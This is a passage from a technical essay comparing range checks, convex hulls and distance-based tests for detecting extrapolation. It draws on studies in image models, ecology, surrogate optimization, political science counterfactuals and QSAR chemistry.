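When the data occupy only a small fraction of the box, most of the box is unfamiliar to a model, but the model may still be accurate there. For example, a linear model that has exactly learned a linear response is right at every corner. To measure the errors, experimenters need test points whose correct answers they know, and the results depend heavily on where those points come from. Some experimenters draw them from the training distribution, some change the correlations between features, and some let an optimizer search for the point with the best predicted value.

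### New points from the training distribution

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, asked how often new data fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They call a prediction interpolation if the new point lies in the hull and extrapolation otherwise.

"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" used 500,000 trials on simulated data to estimate the chance of interpolation, meaning that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the samples. With independent normal features, the number of samples needed to keep that chance constant grew exponentially with the number of features. The paper reports the same growth for data on a one-dimensional curved path, so a low intrinsic dimension didn't help. But when the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding features made no difference. The paper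 concludes that the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. The volume of the data's region depends instead on the intrinsic dimension, through the tube formula. Data along a thin curved path through 30 features can therefore leave almost the whole box empty, while new points from the same path still fall outside the hull of the existing samples.

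Balestriero and colleagues also state a theorem, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988), for N samples spread evenly inside a d-dimensional ball. In their version, as d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. The first half of this can't be right. For each sample, draw a small ball whose diameter is the line from the centre of the large ball to that sample. A point x is inside the small ball of sample p if x·p ≥ x·x. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of the samples, so it meets this condition for at least one of them, and the small balls therefore cover the hull. Each has at most half the radius of the large ball, and so at most 2^(−d) of its volume. It follows that

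chance that a new point lies in the hull ≤ N / 2^d.

For 30 features, the stated threshold is about 1,100 samples, but that many samples can enclose at most about one new point in a million. Enclosing half of all new points would take at least 540 million samples. The threshold instead applies to whether any of the N samples lies in the hull of the others. By the same bound, the chance of that is at most N²/2^d, which is below 1/d² when N is below the threshold. The correction shows that interpolation is even rarer than the paper claims, which strengthens its conclusion.

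Balestriero and colleagues tested real images using ResNet18, an image-recognition network that represents each picture as 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images. The table gives their results for a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The last column gives the false-alarm count for range checks, calculated as 2d/(N+1).

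| Images | Training images | In the hull, 10 features | In the hull, 20 features | In the hull, 30 features | Range check's false-alarm bound, 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% | 0.12% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% | 0.12% |
| ImageNet | 1,000,000 | 90% | 26% | 1% | 0.006% |

The exact shares depend on the features drawn, and the MNIST figure for 20 features varied by 17 percentage points either way. An untrained network and a random projection of the pixels showed the same decline, and with 30 features the hull never contained more than 22% of the test images.

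With 30 CIFAR features, a convex hull check would reject practically every ordinary image. A range check would reject at most about one in 800, but it would also accept every point in the empty parts of the box that the ranges define.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that leaving the hull is no sign of poor performance, since the best image models nearly always operate outside it. Their argument doesn't show that the empty part of the box is harmless, because test images outside the hull still come from the training distribution, like the point between two upper samples of the ring. A test set drawn from that distribution contains too few points in the empty region to measure the error there. Good accuracy outside the hull is a reason not to use the hull as a monitor, but it isn't evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of features.

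*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review of models that predict the behaviour of atoms and molecules, still defines points outside the hull as out-of-distribution and links them to higher uncertainty and lower accuracy. It calls the method impractical in high dimensions because it requires too much computation. Computation is the smaller problem, since a linear program can test one query at a time. The larger problem is that, by this definition, nearly every CIFAR test image in the 30-feature experiment would be out-of-distribution.

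### Points made by changing the correlations

Ecologists often model where a species lives using the climate of one region, then apply the model to another region or a future climate. Temperature and rainfall may be related differently in the new climate, even if each stays within its old range. This change, called collinearity shift, moves points into the empty part of the box.

In *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, Chen, Liang and Feng tested models on simulated data with three normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The response was a weighted sum of the features plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the more complex versions added a squared term and a product of two features. They trained a general linear model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 1,000 points. For the test data,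 they redrew one feature so that its correlation with another ranged from −0.9 to 0.9 while its own distribution stayed the same. A range check fitted to the training data would accept at least 99.4% of these test points on average.

The prediction error doubled when the correlation changed by more than about 0.9. The error grew most when the features had been strongly correlated in training. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2013 simulation study by Dormann and colleagues, where small changes in correlation had little effect, but errors grew with every type of model when a high correlation fell to almost zero.

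For a linear model with two such features, we can calculate the effect. Let the correlation be ρ in training and ρ′ in the test. The average squared error caused by imprecise weights is then multiplied by

(1 − ρρ′) / (1 − ρ²).

If the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0, this factor is 5.3, so the typical error is √5.3 ≈ 2.3 times as large, in line with the simulations. If it falls to −0.9, the typical error is 3.1 times as large. If the correlation starts at 0.3, even a fall to −0.9 raises the typical error by only 18%, because the training data already covered most of the box.

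These averages don't show how large the error is in the corners, because most test points stay near the middle even after the correlation changes. With 1,000 samples, each feature's recorded range runs from about −3.2 to 3.2. With a training correlation of 0.9, the expected squared error is 90 times the training average at (3, −3), which the range check accepts, and 8 times the average at (4, 4), which it rejects.

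Chen and colleagues also raised the values of one feature by a multiple of its training range, which they call predictor novelty. A rise of 0.4 times the range doubled the error, and overall predictor novelty did more damage than changing the correlation. This is weaker evidence for range checks than it seems, because part of the damage comes from new combinations of familiar values. The range of 1,000 normal samples spans about 6.5 standard deviations, so a rise of 0.4 times the range is 2.6 standard deviations and leaves about three quarters of the raised values within the recorded range. If the features were strongly correlated, the rise also moves these points off the diagonal. In the two-feature linear model, it multiplies the squared error by 4.4 if the features were uncorrelated in training and by 19 if their correlation was 0.9.

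The random forest was less robust to both changes than the linear model. A forest predicts averages of training responses, so its predictions stay flat once a feature leaves its range. Chen and colleagues consider the forest reliable only if the rise is below 0.2 times the range and the correlation changes by less than 0.9.

The multiples for the linear model are relative to a very small error. With 1,000 samples and four fitted numbers, a correct linear model typically misses the noise-free response by about 0.03. Doubling that error makes it about 0.06, which is still small compared with the noise of 0.5. Chen and colleagues gave the linear models the right terms, and a model of the right form can predict accurately in an empty region if it has enough data.

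A model with the wrong terms can make very large errors in the empty region. Suppose the response contains 1.5 times the product of two features that have a correlation of 0.99 in training, and an engineer fits the square of the first feature instead of the product. The two terms are nearly equal in training, so the scatter around the predictions rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. At (3, −3), the product is −9 and the square is 9, so the prediction is wrong by about 1.5 × 18 = 27. Testing on held-out samples from the training distribution would not reveal this error.

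Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, modeled the distributions of 22 real carnivore species in North America and nine marsupial species in Australia. They ran Maxent, a widely used program that predicts a species' distribution from recorded sightings, with up to four of 19 climate variables. For each species they divided the sightings into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth. They did this once with the groups spread over the map like a checkerboard and once with each group in a separate block, so that the model had to make predictions for a new area.

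Feng and colleagues found that removing highly correlated variables made no significant difference to performance. Models transferred significantly worse when correlations changed between training and test areas, and when the climate was new. They measured newness as the distance of test locations from the centre of the training climate. This distance can be large because a value is outside its training range or because values that are each within range form an unusual combination. Their data therefore support the claim that changed correlations do harm, but don't show how much harm occurs within the ranges. Simulations can separate these two cases because the experimenter controls each feature's distribution, but the result then depends on the response the experimenter chose.

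### Points chosen by an optimizer

An optimizer searches the empty region for the best prediction rather than sampling at random, so it often picks the point where the model errs most in the optimizer's favour. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The candidate with the best prediction is then overrated by 3.2 on average. A large empty region contains many more candidates, and the model's errors there are usually larger. Experiments with optimizers therefore measure something close to the worst-case error in the empty region, not the average.

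In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict critics' wine scores from chemical measurements, then searched for the measurements with the best predicted score. In real wines, pH falls as acidity rises. When only each feature's range limited the search, the optimizer chose a combination that completely broke this pattern. There would be no reason to trust the predicted score even if someone could make such a wine.

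Wine scores for new recipes are unknown, so for their main experiment Shi and colleagues used seven mathematical functions whose lowest values are known. They drew 1,000 points for each dataset from a normal distribution with random correlations, added noise, and trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network. An optimizer then searched for the input with the lowest prediction. Ten datasets for each function and three models for each dataset gave 210 cases. The baseline restricted the optimizer only to the bounding box, and the alternatives added a tighter region:

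- The convex hull of the training points.
- An ellipsoid of limited Mahalanobis distance.
- A limit on the distance to the nearest training point.
- A one-class support vector machine, which draws a smooth boundary around the data.
- An isolation forest, which cuts the space at random values of single features and excludes regions that only a few cuts separate from the rest.

The next table gives the average true value at the chosen point when the model was a neural network. The lowest possible value is 0 for all four functions. The second column gives the true value at the training point with the lowest observed outcome.

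| Function | Best training point | Box only | Convex hull | Mahalanobis limit | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, 4 features | 110 | 9,026 | 1,015 | 1,137 | 107 |
| Quintic, 5 features | 236 | 5,069 | 231 | 401 | 81 |
| Qing, 8 features | 54 | 2,226 | 132 | 138 | 48 |
| Rastrigin, 10 features | 63 | 238 | 102 | 124 | 121 |

When the box was its only limit, the optimizer did worse on all four functions than using the best training point would have. On Powell's function, the network's prediction at the chosen point was wrong by 11,487 on average, which is more than the true value of 9,026. The network must therefore have predicted negative values on some datasets, even though the function is never negative.

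Across all 210 cases, the isolation forest closed 73% of the gap between the box's result and the true minimum. The nearest-neighbour limit closed 58%, the Mahalanobis limit 46% and the hull 44%. The isolation forest gave a better result than the box in 194 cases and a worse one in 15. Each of its cuts uses a single feature, but many cuts together divide the box into small cells, and the forest can exclude those in empty corners.

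A region based on principal components did worst, closing 21% of the gap. It fixed only the direction in which the data vary least, so the optimizer could still move far from the data in every other direction within the box.

The type of model mattered about as much as the region. When the box was the only constraint, the average true value on Powell's function was 30,014 for linear regression, 9,026 for the neural network and 689 for the random forest. A random forest can't predict an outcome better than the best one in its training data, because it averages training outcomes, and this limits the false gain an optimizer can find. Linear regression has no such limit, and its optimum lies at a corner of the box, as in the reward examples. It also explained almost none of the variation in these functions, so nobody would normally optimize over it. Including it makes the average improvement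 across all 210 cases larger than it would be with useful models.

The design also favours tighter regions, because Shi and colleagues centred the training data on the true minimum. Any method that keeps the optimizer near the middle of the data moves it towards the right answer, and choosing the average training point would have been almost perfect. They repeated the experiment after removing the points near the minimum, and the isolation forest still gave the best result for 14 of 21 combinations of function and model, but the remaining data were still centred on the minimum. This problem affects the prediction errors less than the true values. The isolation forest reduced the prediction errors by 82% on average, and the hull reduced them by 50%.

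A tighter region can also exclude real improvements. In the repeated experiment, on a function called Peaks whose minimum is −6.55, the random forest reached −2.39 with only the box and −1.92 with the isolation forest.

The closest thing to a practical test comes from food aid. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, looked for the cheapest food basket that meets nutritional needs and people will eat. A simulator scored 121,589 baskets of 25 foods for palatability, from 0 for inedible to 1 for perfect. They trained several models to predict this score and required the chosen basket to have a predicted score of at least 0.5. For 100 sets of prices, they compared the predicted score of the cheapest basket with the simulator's score. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for four of the models.

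| Model | Held-out baskets | Optimized baskets, no hull | Optimized baskets, inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

For a basket that barely meets the requirement, an error of 0.5 most likely means the true score is near 0, and nobody would eat the food. The boosted trees were much more accurate than linear regression on held-out baskets, but without the hull they were just as wrong about optimized baskets. Held-out accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well a model would perform under optimization.

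However, the version without the hull took no upper limits from the data. Baskets only had to meet the nutritional requirements and contain no negative quantities. Some may have contained more of one food than any training basket, and a range check would have rejected those. So the experiment shows how much the hull helps, but it doesn't isolate the harm done inside the box. Shi and colleagues' baseline does isolate it, because it confines the optimizer to the box.

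The hull works better here than the image results might suggest. A hull in 30 dimensions rejects most ordinary inputs, which is a serious problem for a monitor that has to accept nearly all of them but may matter little to an optimizer that needs only one good point. The main drawback in the food problem was computing time, which rose from 0.5 to 60 seconds per solution for the boosted trees. Splitting the baskets into 50 clusters and solving the problem separately for each cluster reduced the time by 89% and made the solutions less than 0.25% more expensive on average.

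Maragno and colleagues also responded to Balestriero and colleagues. They let the optimizer go up to a distance ε beyond the hull, since models often predict well there. They used a decision tree, 200 random sets of prices and a simplified problem without the nutritional requirements. As ε grew, the baskets became cheaper. Their true palatability stayed close to the required 0.5 until ε reached about 0.25, so the model worked only a short way beyond the hull. This limit isn't general, because it depends on the model, the problem and the units of the features.

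In a second application, designing chemotherapy regimens, Maragno and colleagues describe each of 28 drugs by three features: whether patients receive it, its average daily dose and its highest single dose. A range check would accept a regimen that doesn't include a drug but gives a positive dose of it. The hull excludes such a regimen without an extra rule. The first feature is always 0 or 1 in the training data, so a weighted average of trials can have a value of 0 for it only if all those trials omit the drug, and in those trials both doses are 0.

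The box is also the default in commercial software. The prediction profiler in JMP, a statistics program from SAS, shows how a model's prediction changes as the user moves each feature, and can search for the best settings. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, explain that the profiler limits each continuous feature to its range in the data unless the user adds further limits.

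In one example, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. A profiler searching for the highest prediction chose a point with high LDL cholesterol and low total cholesterol. No patient can have this combination, because LDL is part of the total, so nobody can measure how wrong the prediction is. The point's leverage, which is the variance of the model's estimate divided by the variance of the noise, was 8.62. The highest leverage of any training patient was 0.18, so the standard error of the estimate was about seven times as large at the chosen point as for that patient.

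Ash and colleagues' second example shows that moving outside the data doesn't always improve even the predicted result. A company that makes steel drive shafts wanted the process settings least likely to leave pits in the surface, and had records of 6,253 production runs. When the ranges were the only limits, the optimizer chose settings that broke the correlations between many process variables. They then added an ellipsoidal limit based on Hotelling's T², a squared Mahalanobis distance. The new settings were much closer to past practice, and their predicted quality was practically the same. The company would have to run both settings to learn which is actually better.

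The ellipsoidal limit can miss unusual points when data are scarce. Ash and colleagues estimate the correlations in a way that pulls them towards zero if there are few samples, so that chance correlations don't cause false alarms. They tested the limit on points placed along a line from the centre of the data to a corner of the box. It kept false alarms below 5%, but with few samples it missed many of the mildly unusual points. With 100 features and far fewer samples than features, it also missed many of the more unusual ones.

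*Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) adapts the trusted region to problems where the optimizer chooses a shape and how to fly it together. A model estimates the aerodynamic forces, and the conditions it must handle depend on the manoeuvres, which change with the design. Requiring accurate predictions under all conditions would reject good designs because of conditions they never meet, while checking only a fixed list could miss some that they do. The method therefore gives each condition a score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance from the training data, and requires a high enough score only along the design's own best trajectories. The score can come from the density of the training data or from the disagreement between several models.

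Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because the states an agent visits change as it learns. In their reward-hacking experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues compare the total reward of policies, so their results don't show how much of the loss came from states in which every feature was within its training range. An experimenter could find out by training the same agents with a range check that blocks out-of-range states and measuring how much of the loss remains.

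## Real datasets: how many queries pass every range yet lie away from the data

In the experiments above, researchers chose where to put the test points. In ordinary use, the share of queries that pass every range check but lie far from the data depends heavily on how people choose their queries. Political scientists often start with a real country and change one thing about it. Chemists query whatever new compound needs a prediction, and ecologists apply a model to another region or a future climate.

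### Political science: switching a country's regime

Political scientists often ask how democracy affects a country, for example whether it makes the state less likely to collapse. Researchers fit a model to country-years (records of one country in one year) and then predict the outcome for the same country under a different regime. King and Zeng tested how far these hypothetical countries lie from the real ones. Their features were trade openness, infant mortality, the share of the population in the military, population density, the effectiveness of the legislature, and two 0/1 indicators that together mark a country as an autocracy, a partial democracy or a full democracy.

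They switched all 4,039 autocracies to full democracies and all 1,775 full democracies to autocracies, and left the other five features as observed. All 5,814 switched cases pass a range check, because only the indicators changed and each indicator takes both 0 and 1 in the data. Yet only 28.4% of them were in the convex hull of the data.

| Switch | Cases | Outside any range | Inside the convex hull | Average share of the data nearby |
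|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 0% | 53.1% | 5.5% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 0% | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 0% | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 0% | 61.8% | 4.2% |

The average of a zero-or-one indicator equals 1 only if every case in the average has a 1. So an autocracy imagined as a full democracy is in the hull only if its other five features lie in the hull of the real full democracies, and for 82% of the autocracies they don't.

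Dependence between regime type and other variables is probably the main reason most autocracies fall outside the hull of the full democracies. Full democracies tend to have conditions that most autocracies lack, such as low infant mortality. A shortage of democracies can't be the main reason, because the data contain fewer partial democracies than full ones, yet 62% of the autocracies fit inside the hull of the partial democracies and only 18% inside the hull of the full ones.

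The range check accepts all of the following cases, while the hull test separates them mostly as a historian would expect. Canada as an autocracy and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy, both in 1996, are outside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 and Hungary as a full democracy in 1989 are inside it. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, add that a switch from partial to full democracy in Haiti was inside the hull in the early to mid-1990s but well outside by 1996, because conditions in the country had worsened.

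In the last column of the table, a country-year counts as nearby if its Gower distance from the switched case is below about 0.1. With seven features, a difference in one indicator adds 1/7, or 0.14, so only real cases of the new regime can count as nearby. If the three groups make up the whole dataset, no more than 25% of it can be near an imagined full democracy, so 2.4% is about a tenth of the cases that could have counted.

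The same reasoning explains why the figures for opposite switches differ. Both come from the same pairs of one autocracy and one full democracy, and differ only in which group they average over. Multiplying 2.4% by 4,039 and 5.5% by 1,775 gives about 97 both times. The hull percentages don't have this symmetry, so they show a real difference between the two directions.

### When two good models disagree

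Nobody can check a prediction about an autocratic Canada, so King and Zeng look at how much the answer depends on the choice of model. Suppose two models agree at the centre of the data, and their predictions change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. At a distance D from the centre, they can then disagree by at most

(L₁ + L₂) × D.

The limit on how much the models can disagree grows with distance, but the actual disagreement may be small. Finding out whether they disagree on a distant query requires running them.

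In their 2007 paper, King and Zeng did this for Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis's study of civil wars. The study's regression covers 122 wars and 11 features. One feature marks the wars, at most seven, in which the United Nations ran a peacekeeping operation that also did civilian work such as election oversight. According to the regression, such an operation multiplies the odds of successful peacebuilding by 23.

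When King and Zeng switched this indicator for every war, none of the 122 switched cases was in the hull. All 122 pass the range check on the original features, for the same reason as the switched countries. On average, only 1.3% of the real wars were near each switched case.

They then added one term to the regression, the product of the UN indicator and the war's duration. The two versions gave almost the same predictions for all but six of the real wars, but their predictions for the switched wars were almost unrelated. In the original version, a UN operation multiplies the odds by 23 whatever the length of the war. In the new version, the factor is about 3 for a war of 20 months and about 330 for a war of 150 months, assuming that the data record duration in months. The data on the 122 wars aren't enough to determine which version is closer to the truth.

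### Is the hull too strict?

The most direct criticism came from Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*. Using simulated data, they argued that the hull and distance tests often report extrapolation where there is no risk of it. They call this the n/k problem because the tests flag extrapolation more often when there are few data points (n) for the number of explanatory variables (k). They conclude that the tests are too severe for many datasets in political science.

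In the peacekeeping data, a war without a UN operation that is switched to having one lies in the hull of the data only if it lies in the hull of the seven or fewer wars that had one. Seven points span at most six dimensions, and there are ten other features, so practically no other war could lie in that hull, however the features are related. At least 115 of the 122 exclusions were therefore almost certain before anyone looked at the values.

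King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that the alarms are correct because a thousand observations can't come close to filling a space of ten variables. They reran their critics' simulation and found that the average distance from each point to the nearest one in the comparison group grew as they added variables and shrank as they added data, just as the alarms did.

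The two sides also define extrapolation differently. According to King and Zeng, their critics count a query as extrapolation only if it lies outside the support of the assumed population. King and Zeng object that no query lies outside the support of a normal distribution, and that researchers almost never know the population.

The critics have the better case on whether a monitor should reject a query as foreign, because a hull in many dimensions rejects a large share of ordinary points, as the image experiments showed. King and Zeng are right that sparse data near a query are a good reason to doubt that the data can decide between two models there. But they go too far in dismissing as false their critics' claim that there is a mechanical upper limit on the share of data that can be nearby. Data can in principle lie anywhere, but the regime data do have such a limit, the 25% given above.

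Neither side could compare its alarms with actual errors, because nobody can observe what would have happened had the regime been switched. Chemists can make this comparison by measuring a compound after predicting its properties.

### Chemistry: the applicability domain

Chemists use statistical models called quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs) to predict a compound's properties from its structure. The features are numbers, called descriptors, that describe the structure. A QSAR's applicability domain is the set of compounds for which its predictions are reliable.

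Regulators care about this domain. Since 2007, the European law REACH has let companies support a safety assessment with model predictions when experimental data are lacking, if they can justify the model. In 2004, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles for validating such models, one of which requires a defined domain.

The simplest definition of a QSAR model's applicability domain is the bounding box of its training compounds. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues compared this box with tighter regions, using compounds that chemists had already measured, in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (2012).

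Sahigara and colleagues took two existing neural networks, Model 2 and Model 5, that predict the bioconcentration factor, a measure of how strongly a chemical builds up in living things. Each network has five descriptors and 378 training compounds. The first test set has 95 compounds from a random split of the same collection. The second has 108 compounds from the validation data of another program, EPI Suite, after the researchers removed 49 that were also in the training collection and one with an inadequate structure.

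Each cell in the next table gives the number of compounds that a method excluded. The number in brackets is the root-mean-square error of the excluded compounds minus that of the accepted ones, so a positive number means that the model predicted the excluded compounds less accurately. Errors are on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The Mahalanobis and neighbour methods use a cut-off that accepts 95% of the training compounds.

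| Method | Model 2, random test set (95) | Model 5, random test set (95) | Model 2, EPI Suite (108) | Model 5, EPI Suite (108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 0 | 0 | 2 (+1.80) | 1 (+0.04) |
| Box along principal axes | 2 (+0.37) | 0 | 3 (+1.53) | 2 (+0.02) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 (−0.17) | 5 (−0.33) | 5 (+0.16) | 6 (−0.28) |
| Distance to five nearest neighbours | 8 (0.00) | 1 (−0.33) | 13 (+0.86) | 7 (+0.33) |
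| Convex hull | 22 (−0.05) | 16 (+0.05) | 31 (+0.37) | 21 (+0.05) |
| Estimated density | 29 (+0.16) | 28 (+0.06) | 46 (+0.37) | 47 (+0.46) |

The differences in the neighbour row are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and counts, because three of the four differences printed in the paper conflict with those numbers.

By the false-alarm count, a box with five features and 378 samples should exclude at most 2.6% of new compounds from the same source. The box excluded none of the 95 new compounds and 1% to 2% of the EPI Suite compounds, so this test did not distinguish the EPI Suite compounds from the random ones.

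The hull excluded 17% to 23% of the random test set, although those compounds came from the same collection as the training data. The density method excluded about 30%. One probable reason is that its cut-off is based on the densities at the training compounds, and each of those compounds raises the density at its own position, which a new compound does not do.

### Were the compounds outside the hull predicted worse?

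The hull lies inside the box, so subtracting the number of compounds outside the box from the number outside the hull gives the number that pass every range but lie outside the hull. Their errors can be calculated from the accuracies that Sahigara and colleagues report.

| Model and test set | In the box but outside the hull | Typical error of these | Typical error inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
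| Model 2, random | 22 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Model 5, random | 16 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Model 2, EPI Suite | 29 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Model 5, EPI Suite | 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Only one of the four comparisons shows a noticeable gap. For Model 2 on the EPI Suite compounds, the typical error rises from a factor of about 5 to nearly 8. With 29 compounds, an error of 0.88 is uncertain by roughly ±0.12, so even this gap could be partly chance.

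In the same test, the box excluded only two of the 108 compounds, but they accounted for 18% of Model 2's total squared error. The model's typical error on those two was about 2.6, a factor of more than 300. Chemists measure such a model by Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls as the squared error grows. Excluding the two compounds raised Q² from 0.616 to 0.678. The hull raised it to 0.721 but excluded 31 compounds, each of which would then need a laboratory test or another model.

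Sahigara and colleagues also tried an ellipsoid, which did no better than the box. They set its Mahalanobis limit at the most distant training compound, so it accepts all the training data, as the box does. It excluded no compound in either test set for either model. The stricter limit in the first table excluded some, but in three of four cases the model predicted those compounds better than the rest.

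Tighter regions gave their best results on the EPI Suite compounds, with the neighbour and density methods. The neighbour method raised Model 2's Q² to 0.745 by excluding 13 compounds. The density method raised Model 5's from 0.633 to 0.813, but it excluded 47 of the 108 compounds. Both methods identify regions with few training compounds, whatever the shape of the data.

Sahigara and colleagues recommend trying all the available methods before assessing a new set of compounds. Their results give little reason to worry about the empty part of the box in this application, but they cover only two models of one property, with five descriptors each. Also, no one searched for compounds with extreme predictions, as an optimizer would.

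### Ecology: two kinds of novelty

An ecologist who applies a species model to a new climate wants to know where the model is extrapolating. In *Here Be Dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) proposed a measure that separates two kinds of novelty: type 1, where at least one feature is outside its training range, and type 2, where every feature is within its range but the combination is new.

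For type 1, the method measures how far each out-of-range feature lies beyond its limit, as a share of that feature's range, and adds these shares as negative numbers. A place that scores zero passes every range check. The method then gives that place a second score, its squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the largest squared distance of any training point. If this ratio is above 1, the combination of feature values is new.

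The delivery robot that drove into a wall is an extreme case of type 2. Its reading of 0.2 m/s and 9.8 A has a type 1 score of zero and a type 2 score of about 155.

How much of a map falls into each type depends on how the features were related in training. Suppose a model has two normally distributed features and 1,000 training points, and in the new region each feature keeps its distribution but their correlation changes. At most about 0.4% of the new places would then be out of range. The table gives the expected share with type 2 novelty.

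| Correlation in training | Correlation in the new region | Places with a new combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 23% |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | −0.9 | 2% |

A range check would miss nearly all the novelty when features in the training data are strongly correlated, but there is little novelty to miss when they are weakly correlated. This agrees with the collinearity-shift simulations described earlier.

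Sahigara and colleagues' compounds can be sorted in the same way, because the ellipsoid through the most distant training compound is the boundary for type 2 novelty. Of the 108 EPI Suite compounds, two have type 1 novelty for Model 2 and one has it for Model 5. None has type 2 novelty for either model.

A single outlier in the training data can stretch the ellipsoid, just as it can stretch a range. The ellipsoid also rates the centre of the data as the most familiar point, even when no data occur there. For example, the centre of the ring of compass readings scores 0, the lowest possible score, although no heading can produce that reading.

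Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, introduce a measure that avoids this. They divide the distance from a point to its nearest training point by the average distance between training points, after scaling the features and giving more weight to those that matter more to the model. They then compare the result with the values for training points held out in cross-validation. On the ring, the centre scores about 0.75, while a typical reading among 10,000 scores about 0.003, so the hole stands out. Like the other distance tests, the measure is sensitive to the number of samples.

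### Why the counts differ

The table compares the box with the hull wherever both counts are available.

| Queries | Features | Training cases | Outside the box | Outside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds from a random split | 5 | 378 | 0% | 17–23% |
| Compounds from EPI Suite | 5 | 378 | 1–2% | 19–29% |
| Full democracies switched to autocracies | 7 | about 7,200 | 0% | 47% |
| Autocracies switched to full democracies | 7 | about 7,200 | 0% | 82% |
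| Civil wars with the UN indicator switched | 11 | 122 | 0% | 100% |

How many queries pass every range check yet lie away from the data depends mostly on where the queries come from. A new compound's descriptors fit together because they all describe a real molecule. But if a country's regime depends on its other features, switching the regime alone moves the case off the data.

The chemists' hull and the hull of real full democracies both have five free features. The chemists' hull had 378 compounds and excluded about a fifth of ordinary new ones. The democracies' hull has 1,775 cases, so a shortage of samples should exclude less than a fifth of the switched autocracies, unless the countries are spread much more unevenly than the compounds. It excluded 82% of them, so most of those exclusions seem to come from real differences between the regimes.

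The strength of the dependence decides how far a changed feature moves the case. According to King and Zeng's 2007 paper, analysts commonly set every control variable to its average and move the variable of interest from its 25th to its 75th percentile. The resulting queries always pass the range check. With normally distributed features, each of the two end points has a Mahalanobis distance from the centre of

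0.67 / √(1 − R²),

where R² is the share of that variable's variance that the others explain. If R² is 0.5, the distance is 0.95, which is closer to the centre than most real cases. If R² is 0.99, it is 6.7, and with six features the smallest region that contains 99% of the data ends at 4.1. The same routine can therefore be harmless in one dataset and badly misleading in another, and its queries are inside the box in both.

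King and Zeng suggest keeping such questions closer to the data by changing related variables together. A researcher can ask what democracy and a higher income would jointly do to a country, instead of what democracy would do with income held constant. The joint question has more real-world examples, but it may not be the one the researcher cares about.

The number of features matters mainly relative to the number of samples. The hull was useless for the civil wars because a handful of UN operations had to cover ten dimensions. The range check was not affected this way and accepted every switched war.

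For the compounds, the box did about as well as the hull or the ellipsoid, and it rejected far fewer compounds than the hull did. The queries there were real molecules described by only five features. The box flagged none of the switched regimes or wars.

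## Box-shaped monitors in software and neural networks

Chemists can run a bounding-box check in a few lines of code with *BoundingBoxADChecker*, from the Python library scikit-fingerprints. It checks whether a compound's descriptors fall within set ranges. By default, the limits are each descriptor's smallest and largest values in the training data, but the user can replace them with percentiles or with limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. The user can also allow a set number of descriptors to fall outside their ranges.

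Data pipelines in other fields often use a similar test, in which a validation tool compares each column of a new batch of records with a stored minimum and maximum before the batch reaches a model. If the rules for a table of job applicants allow ages from 16 to 75 and from 0 to 50 years of experience, they accept a 17-year-old with 40 years of experience unless another rule links the two columns.

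### What trimming the ranges does

Percentile limits are attractive because one faulty training value can stretch a range set by the minimum and maximum. But each feature trimmed this way adds a fixed share of false alarms, which more data doesn't reduce. The table shows the share of familiar inputs that a check rejects when the features are independent.

| Independent features | Full range, 10,000 samples | 1st to 99th percentile | 1st to 99th percentile, one violation allowed |
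|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 2% | 87% | 60% |

Allowing up to five violations among the 100 features reduces the false alarm rate to 1.5%, but any feature can then take any value, as long as at most four others are out of range. If the delivery robot's check allowed one violation, it would accept a motor current of 5,000 amperes at an ordinary speed.

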